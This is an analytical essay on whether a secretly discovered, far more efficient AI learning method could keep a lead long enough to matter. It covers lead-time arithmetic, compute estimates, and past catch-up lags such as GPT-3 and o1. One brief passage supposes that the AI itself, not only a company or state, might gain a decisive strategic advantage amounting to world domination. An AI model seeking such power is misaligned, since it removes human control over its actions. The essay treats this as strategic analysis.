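# Could a secret lead in efficient general learning last long enough to matter?

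## What is being asked, and what would a lead have to do to matter?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on data, computing power, and learning methods. Data centres are expensive and hard to hide, but a method may fit on a page, and a researcher can remember it and take it to a new employer. A developer with a better method than its rivals can therefore lose its lead within hours.

Efficient general learning is the ability to learn almost anything from far less data and computation than today's large models need. People seem to have something like it, since a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. If one group discovered how to make machines learn this way and told no one, how long could it keep the method secret, and would that be long enough to change anything?

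Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small group working outside mainstream research on large language models discovers a learning method like the one the human brain uses. Byrnes guesses that training such a system to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would take roughly 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips might be enough, whereas the big developers use many thousands. Many researchers doubt that any such method exists.

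The secrecy, at least, is easy to believe in. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Patel asks Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, how machines could be made to learn as people do. Sutskever replies that he has many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". His reply shows that a researcher whose company had raised $3 billion can believe there is a principle to be found, have views on what it is, and decline to share them, though it is no evidence that he has the answer.

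### Insights and weights

The group would be hiding an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, includes in this category a model's design, recipes for training it, ways of refining it afterwards and tricks for running it at lower cost. It excludes chips, raw data and the trained model itself.

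A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds. Thieves who copy a weight file get one working system immediately, without doing any research of their own. A stolen insight doesn't give them a working system, but they can use it to improve every model they build afterward, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made each of their later models more useful.

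Insights are also small enough to pass on in conversation, whereas a file of model weights is far too large. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that many of the industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Anthropic is a frontier company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models, so its own staff know secrets of this kind. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

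And an insight can get away from its owner with no leak at all, because somebody else may have the same idea. Nobody arrives at a rival's weights by coincidence. This makes the life of a secret insight hard to predict even for a group with perfect security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the possible range at anything from weeks to years. (The two kinds of asset do overlap a little: someone who gets hold of the weights can sometimes work out part of the method behind them.)

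### Counting the months

How long a lead lasts depends on three periods. *Secrecy time* runs from the day of the discovery until a capable rival has the same idea, through a leak, theft or independent discovery. *Build time* starts on the same day and is how long the discoverer needs to turn the idea into a system powerful enough to use. *Replication time* is how long a rival who has the idea needs to build an equal system.

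The discoverer's system is ready once the build time has passed. The rival's is ready once the secrecy time has passed and then the replication time as well. The gap between those two dates is the *usable lead*, the period during which the discoverer alone has the working system:

usable lead = secrecy time + replication time − build time

Each aim the discoverer might have has a *required lead*, which is how long the discoverer must be the only one with the system to achieve that aim. The lead matters for that aim if the usable lead is longer than the required lead.

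Suppose a group makes a discovery, keeps it secret for 18 months, and needs 12 months to build a working system from it. A rival needs 6 months once it has the idea. The group has a working system in month 12 and the rival has one in month 24, so the usable lead is 12 months. If the secret gets out after 5 months and nothing else changes, the rival finishes in month 11, a month before the group that made the discovery.

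In the second case, the discoverer uses up its period of secrecy while it is still building. Even in the first case, the group spends 12 of its 18 secret months building before it has anything it can use. It then has 6 months with a working system before the secret gets out, and another 6 while the rival builds.

The same formula can be written another way:

usable lead = secrecy time − (build time − replication time)

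If the rival builds as fast as the discoverer, the bracket is zero and the lead equals the secrecy time. If the rival builds faster, the lead shrinks by the difference in build time. In the example the rival is 6 months faster, so the discoverer finishes first only if the secret lasts more than 6 months.

There are good reasons to expect a rival to move faster than the leader. It may own more chips, and it can skip the dead ends because it starts from a method that already works. But Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea and putting it to use takes time and effort, so its originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even after disclosing it. He adds that developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in compute and data. A rival will therefore replicate the method quickly if it has plenty of both, and may never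 finish if it has neither.

How much compute the method needs therefore matters a great deal, but the direction of its effect isn't obvious. If training takes as little compute as Byrnes supposes, a small group can build the system quickly, but he reckons that tens of thousands of actors could also train one once they knew how. Build time and replication time would both be short, so nearly all of the lead would have to come from secrecy. A commenter on Byrnes's essay expects instead that the first version to work would be crude and wasteful and need a very large cluster of chips, well before anyone could run the method on a gaming computer. In that case, a group without such a cluster would face a long build time, while a rich rival's replication time would stay short.

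The formula leaves some things out. With several rivals, the lead ends when the first of them finishes. A rival may also reach the same level of ability by a quite different method, which can make the secret worth very little even if it never leaks. And a rival that steals the finished weights doesn't need to replicate the work. If that happens in month 14 of the first example, the usable lead is 2 months, however well the group has guarded the idea.

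### How much lead is enough?

The lead a discoverer needs depends on what it wants to do and how quickly its system improves. Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly all fields. Views differ on whether takeoff would last days, months, years or decades, and a given head start matters more the shorter takeoff is. Suppose two projects reach human level a month apart. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has superintelligence for about three weeks before its rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects are nearly level throughout.

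The most ambitious aim is to rule the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the power to do so a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder might be a company, a state or, as in Byrnes's scenario, the AI itself.

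Being the only group with the best system for a while does not by itself amount to domination. In a guest passage in Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined unless its advantage is enormous. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Commenters objected that a would-be ruler would only have to outproduce the parts of the economy that count, such as its armies. On either view, the size of the lead matters as well as its length. For domination, the lead must last until the system is far enough ahead, and a longer lead does not help if the system never gets there.

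Lasting economic or military superiority is a lower bar. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000.

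The comparison is good evidence that a technological edge of a few decades wins a conventional war, but it is no evidence that a year or two with superintelligence would produce such an edge. Automated research would have to compress decades of weapons development into a very short time, and factories would have to keep up. The leader's superiority would last after the rival had an equal system only if the leader had already turned its lead into things the rival could not quickly match, such as weapons in service, factories or captured markets.

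A lead can also give a developer time to be careful. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced AI controllable takes six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a thin lead who stops to do that work may lose first place to someone less scrupulous. Safety might also make the system slower. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the field can use it without falling behind. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model of technological races that supports the same conclusion, and adds that spying will tend to shrink the leader's margin.

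Estimates of how much time safety work needs vary with how much cooperation the estimator assumes. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes several plans for keeping AI systems from acting against human wishes. The most demanding relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. In another, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In a third, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. A usable lead of 12 months would cover the full range in the company plan but only the minimum in the government plan.

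A leader could use the same time to set rules for everyone else, but that is hard to do in secret, because telling rivals that a new method needs regulating also tells them that it exists. Byrnes expects that if word gets out about how the method works, development will speed up until there is no time left to do anything. But keeping it secret would prevent public evaluation of the risks and widespread research on them. He allows that a group far ahead, with excellent secrecy, could "burn" its lead on testing, though he thinks this would realistically slow things down by months, not years.

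Time spent on one of these aims also leaves less for the others. The group in the example could spend 6 of its 12 months on the control work that Bostrom describes, leaving 6 for anything else. To have those 6 months of testing and then a full year of superiority, it would need a usable lead of 18 months. With the same build and replication times, it would have to keep the secret for two years.

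## Is there a far more efficient way of learning left to discover?

How long a lead would last matters only if there is a more efficient method to find. Byrnes's main reason for thinking there is one is the human brain, especially the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, which start out random and learn to see, speak, reason and move a body. The instructions for building all this have to fit in the genome, which isn't large. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees either, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes to their design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which somebody could in principle write as a program.

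Nobody knows how the cortex learns so efficiently. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers are for, and these have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the key insight is still missing, because a correct and complete theory would give a simulation that could do what the cortex does.

The brain does prove that a physical system can learn this way. It doesn't prove that the method is short enough for one person to explain to another, or that it would run cheaply on computer chips, and Byrnes's scenario needs both. (He also believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence. That is a separate bet, and if he loses it, a far cheaper way of learning could still be waiting.)

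The money at stake is a reason to doubt that a far more efficient way of learning remains undiscovered. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, but he lists a few that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote in June 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that a long failure to find an answer doesn't show that it must be intricate, since many proofs look simple in hindsight but took a great deal of work to find. It is also unclear how hard the AI industry has looked. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects a new age of research from 2026. If companies mostly spent those five years scaling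 up known methods, their failure to find a different one is weaker evidence that none exists than one would expect from their budgets.

### The compute and the labour

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed and to train it from scratch, though training might take many months. He expects training on ten data-centre chips to take a couple of weeks. He bases this guess mostly on his views about which brain activity counts as useful computation.

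A commenter under the essay starts from the compute that a brain uses in a lifetime, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and puts the cost of renting that much at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 five years later. Pricing Byrnes's figure and GPT-4's at the same 2025 rate gives:

| Training budget | FLOP | Cost at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | about $13,000 |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | about $200,000 |
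| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about $13 million |

Spread over thirty years, the lifetime estimate comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or two for each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). The estimate is too low if a synapse does much more useful work than that, whereas Byrnes favors one about fifteen times lower. This is hard to settle without knowing how the cortex works. But even if the lifetime estimate is a hundred times too low, the computation would cost around $20 million, which plenty of companies could afford.

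Byrnes thinks that once the method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it the rest of the way to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence and the same stretch takes millions of person-years. His estimate excludes the research needed to reach that starting point, which he thinks is most of the work.

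Byrnes reasons that a language model becomes useful early, at a modest level of ability, because it copies human text. A brain-like system would learn more as AlphaZero did, the DeepMind program that started with the rules of a board game and improved by playing against itself. Such a system couldn't do anything that language models can't until it understood a great deal. By then, he argues, it would need little more to reach superintelligence, since its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look through 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's own solution. He expects the whole process to take two years at most. If he is right, the discoverer would need little time to build the system, and outsiders would see nothing worth copying until close to the end.

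### Would a cruder version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, in the longest reply under the essay, predicts that the first version would be crude and wasteful. He accepts that a better method may exist but doubts that it would arrive all at once. Developers could combine the early version with language models, or train it on far more human text than any person could read. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also isn't persuaded that a method with a simple core would take little work to develop. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet it took years of research to get there.

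Greenblatt uses the game of Go to estimate how much ability improves with compute. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go purely by self-play. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, about the level of the thousandth-best human player, to 4000, somewhat above the best. That took slightly less than three times the compute and covered about 1.9 standard deviations of human ability, if there are between 100,000 and a million players. At face value, ten times the compute adds about 4 standard deviations. Greenblatt thinks this is on the high side, because comparisons within a single run can make progress look too fast, so he uses a range of 2 to 4. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI at the level of top humans, he expects only 1.2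 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the last 3 standard deviations, from the best human upward, would alone take about 300 times more compute.

A small group could still use the method despite these multipliers. Three hundred times Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP is 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 took. Greenblatt's figure for an early version matters more. He imagines it needing a thousand times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts, which would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $200 million at the commenter's rate. A group without that much money could have the right idea but be unable to show that it works.

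Byrnes agrees that the method will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the bad stage will look unimpressive and end quickly. He also doesn't think imitation would help much. When a colleague says something baffling, a clever person asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it instead would get in the way of learning. Byrnes compares today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were respectable players until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt replies that the comparison fits his own view better, because it implies that language models will first automate a good deal of human work, and that their successor will then overtake them over a year or two with vast computing resources.

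Another commenter argues from evolution, which proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of separately useful innovations, perhaps 20, each hard to find, and a developer with half of them would already have something useful. A third participant is less sure and offers the steam engine as an analogy. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder working engines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

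Greenblatt's picture seems more likely for research done in the open, because developers with big clusters have strong reasons to try a half-working idea. But they can only do so if they know about it. If a small group keeps its crude version secret, nobody else can combine it with a language model or run it on a huge cluster, so the gradual arrival happens more slowly or not at all. A frontier company that made the discovery could do both in private.

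Researchers may also have little left to learn from the cortex. One commenter quotes Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who works on machine learning, as saying that current models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter adds that several quite different designs now match the Transformer, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating it. That suggests that the designs face a shared limit and that most gains come from scale. It might equally mean that they share a weakness in how they learn, since developers train them in much the same way on much the same text.

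### Is the gap with human learning real?

Children learn from fewer words than large models do. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on what individual children heard, puts a child's input in early development at 10 to 100 million words, compared with 1 to 10 trillion for many large models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) gives figures of about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a person from birth to adulthood and tens to hundreds of trillions for frontier models. He calls this close to a millionfold difference.

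A LessWrong post from June 2026, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that most of the gap between people and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move. In one experiment the post describes, researchers disguised the ladders, enemies and platforms in a simple video game, and people took over 20 minutes to finish it instead of under 2. Children also learn words along with sights and sounds. By the post's estimate, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier model's training text contains. Companies have also had little reason to economise on data while more of it was cheap. Researchers who have tried to economise have done well. EfficientZero V2, which plans inside a learned model of the game it is playing,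 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play.

Patel has answers to several of these points. The genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so we can't have inherited a trained model from evolution. We may have inherited good settings and goals for learning. People who are born blind or deaf miss most of the information that comes through the senses and are just as intelligent. Byrnes makes the same argument about the senses, and it is hard to rebut. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, considers whether the gap exists because children choose what to learn. In theory that could explain the whole gap, but what children actually choose doesn't look very informative.

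Then there is size. The brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest models are rumoured to have parameters, and bigger models need less data. How much less follows from the "Chinchilla" law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below. The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a developer splits a compute budget optimally, the parameter term is about 0.8 times the size of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large for the same loss. Because the data term changes so slowly with D, the model could reach that loss with about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still far less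 than a million.

The law describes models that see each text roughly once, however, and a brain can go over its memories many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with fixed data and unlimited compute. They combined repeated passes over the text, stronger safeguards against memorising it, larger models and groups of models that pool their predictions. This matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data at 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person's upbringing. Fairly simple changes can therefore cut the data needed by a factor of five, and Kim and colleagues reached 17.5 in further training on mathematical text, but these methods require more compute.

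The gap between children and language models may also vary with the child's age and with what is being learned, which these comparisons don't allow for. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. An exponent of 1 would mean that an older toddler learns as much from an hour of talk as a younger one. The children's exponents averaged between 10.6 and 13.3, so they learned far more from later hours. Small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had exponents of around 1. An inherited head start would raise a child's vocabulary curve without steepening it. The steepening might come from a better learning method, but Frank also mentions maturing memory and faster processing, and the records rely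 on parents' reports. Language models do better on grammar than the headline gap would suggest. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), models trained on 100 million words or less don't consistently reach human level on syntax tests, but much of what they learn comes from the first 10 million.

Some gap in data remains after all the allowances, and it is unclear whether anyone could close it without using much more computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that the known remedies, such as planning, replaying old experience and practising in imagination, all use more computation for each real example. The post concludes that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can supply.

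Byrnes replies in the comments that his compute estimate rests mainly on how much the brain computes and only a little on how much data it sees. He also argues that imagined practice counts as data, so a program that played 40 million imagined games still needed 40 million games. He adds that no existing general learning algorithm would be able to drive after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and libraries followed by 30 hours in a car. The post's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but expects them to look familiar and to need more compute. The brain is the only known system that learns generally from little data and, perhaps, little computation. Whether it uses little computation depends on the disputed estimate of what a synapse does.

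### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Past progress in language models gives some idea of how efficiency tends to improve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models, measured how much more compute the models then needed to do equally well, and tested how different designs performed as they grew. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. Replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, with the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on that scale, and most of the others contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each.

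Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, builds on these results. He estimates that all improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, together probably gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. One of his checks is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. He splits that 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data, and says only that the split is plausible.

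He is interested in an older argument about whether researchers get close to the best version of a method quickly, or spend thousands of person-years collecting small gains that add up to orders of magnitude. He thinks language models support the quick version, but only weakly. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* saying that any long tail of improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, and that a brain-like system wouldn't share this reliance.

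Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with each year's public recipes and text collections. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that the balance may differ in large models, and that the recipes' main contribution was to make huge training runs workable.

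People inside the industry describe many smaller discoveries alongside the large ones. Amodei has guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year through discoveries that often multiply it by 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. Byrnes, who admits he has never trained a language model, suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the efficiency of reaching a level of ability others have already reached improves about 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that Byrnes leaves out training on human feedback and on checkable answers, which let small models do what larger ones couldn't. Counting those would add to the list of large ideas.

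The evidence that most progress comes from a few large ideas is drawn almost entirely from published techniques, and any long list of small improvements is most likely to be among the tricks that companies keep secret. Still, the Transformer shows that one idea can matter more than nearly everything else in a decade. Yet on the smallest budgets that Gundlach and colleagues examined, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer, together gave a gain of only about eightfold. The factor of 352 appears only at 2023 scale, and it is an extrapolation, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters. A small team might therefore have an equally important idea and underrate it because they measured only a modest gain.

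### What there would be to hide

Suppose a discoverer can train models about 800 times more cheaply than anyone else. If the advantage comes from a single idea, only a few people need to know it. A rival would have either all of the advantage or none of it, and could gain it through one careless conversation. The idea would also be useful nearly everywhere. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that the learning algorithm that mastered chess can also master Go, even though a network trained on chess is no good at Go.

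Now suppose the same advantage comes from 20 separate improvements of 1.4 times each. A departing employee who knows ten of them leaves with a 29-fold advantage, which is useful but far short of 800. A thief who wants everything needs the company's code and records, and probably some of its staff. But rivals will find many of the 20 themselves, or substitutes that work as well. With a thousand improvements, nobody could steal them all at once or keep them all exclusive. In the steam-engine case, where nothing works until the last piece is in place, a rival with 19 of the 20 still has nothing, and the secret can survive many leaks.

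A secret training method is less likely to leak through a lab's customers than through its staff. Patel notes that competitors can copy the benefits of good data by training on a public model's answers, but they can't see the model's training tricks in those answers.

Greenblatt's 30-page guide suggests a mixture of the two cases, in which the core idea can be explained in a conversation but the craft around it takes years to learn. Having to learn that craft would slow replication by a rival that had heard only the core idea. It would also slow the discoverer, and a frontier company that overheard the idea might already have much of the craft that a small team still had to learn.

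## How long have leads in machine learning lasted?

Outsiders rarely learn when an AI company first had an idea, so it is hard to measure directly how long past ideas stayed secret. Most of the evidence comes from release dates and test results, which show the lag between one developer's model and the first model from another developer that does as well. This lag can be longer than the time the idea stayed secret, because a rival may have already had the idea but lacked the chips to use it. It can also be shorter, because a rival may match the model without learning the method behind it.

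### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers built similar models over the next two and a half years. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed.

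All three could read the same paper, but they faced different obstacles. Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute, but were held back because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve with size. For most other developers, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models before.

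Waiting made GPT-3 much cheaper to copy. Cottier puts the compute for GPT-3, including trial runs, at about $49 million, and the compute for Meta's OPT-175B at about $6 million. Meta had chips up to six times as efficient and could use software that other developers had released. Once Meta started, the project took only about 78 days, including 33 for training. OpenAI had already described the method in its paper, so secrecy doesn't explain the other 20 months between the two models.

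Publication dates can mislead too. OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine. Because DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, anyone going by the papers would have thought that OpenAI's lead had lasted a year and a half. It actually lasted seven months from GPT-3's publication, or about 11 from when OpenAI could first have published.

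Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have arrived at a model as capable as GPT-3, or at the scaling laws behind it (forerunners of the Chinchilla law), in about six months. His 90% range is 1 to 18 months. This estimate is closer to a secrecy time than any lag is, though it is one researcher's judgement. GPT-3 was also mostly a larger version of a familiar design, at a time when several companies were training bigger and bigger models. A method that nobody else was working towards could take much longer to rediscover.

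### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, just over four months later.

R1 wasn't quite as good. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran the leading models of each period on tests typical of that period and scaled the scores so that the best result was 100. On that scale, R1 began 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out.

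Neither figure measures how long DeepSeek didn't know the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. How long before isn't public. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. If OpenAI waited as long with o1, its real head start over R1 was about 11 months.

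Other companies seem to have worked out the method behind o1 quickly after OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI reports a rumour, which it finds believable, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, over five months after o1. If the rumour is true, the gap between releases is much longer than the time Anthropic needed to get the idea working. The idea also wasn't wholly new to other companies. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

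Compute explains some of DeepSeek's delay, though DeepSeek didn't need as much of it as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. By Epoch AI's figures, more than 80% of R1's compute went into DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. V3 came out only in late December 2024, so DeepSeek may have understood the method well before January and been waiting for a model good enough to apply it to.

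DeepSeek may also have had help from its rivals' models. OpenAI has alleged in a memo to American lawmakers that DeepSeek trained its systems on the outputs of American models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Even if that is true, nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much this training contributed to R1.

Rivals took somewhere between two weeks and four months after the announcement to learn the method. Nobody has a good figure for the time between discovery and announcement, which matters most to a discoverer who plans to tell no one.

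Announcing a result can help rivals a lot even when the method stays secret. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where others put in the effort once they knew it was possible. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics, who knew only the general outline of the design, built a similar program called RoseTTAFold within seven months. On the proteins from a standard competition, it scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and it used about half the compute. DeepMind and the academics published their full methods on the same day. The academics hadn't fully caught up, but seven months is quick for a university group copying an unpublished method from a leading company. Rivals don't get this help if the discoverer hides the result as well as the method.

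### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also catch up by asking a rival's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. People in the industry call this distillation, although the word originally meant training on the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next word. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Google has complained that someone prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to extract the reasoning behind its answers.

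Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek passed R1's abilities on to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude. The savings in compute are harder to estimate because they are enormous on some tests and modest on others. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a developer can get close to a leading model's general abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

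The copies also have weaknesses. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Developers who want a model to reason well in many settings still have to do a lot of their own trial-and-error training.

Distillation can therefore let a rival close a gap in ability without learning the secret. It would probably work less well against a system that learns efficiently and generally. A rival that trained on that system's answers would pick up the skills it already had, but not its ability to learn new ones quickly. The rival would also need access to the system, so a leader could prevent distillation by not selling access, though it would forgo the income.

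### The gaps in 2026

Most of the recent measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, with the best closed ones. Others compare Chinese models with American ones. The results overlap a good deal because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It used the index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI has also used the index to compare Chinese and American models back to 2023.

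The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics, and kept some of the tests private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking, as does a later estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

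| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score higher outright |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
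| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | The open-weight GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leaders, but CAISI put it eight months behind. Developers can train towards a public test, and Epoch AI thinks that the makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. It adds that leading companies don't always release their best models. Both practices make the measured gap too small, so the longer estimates, of six to ten months, are probably more accurate for general ability.

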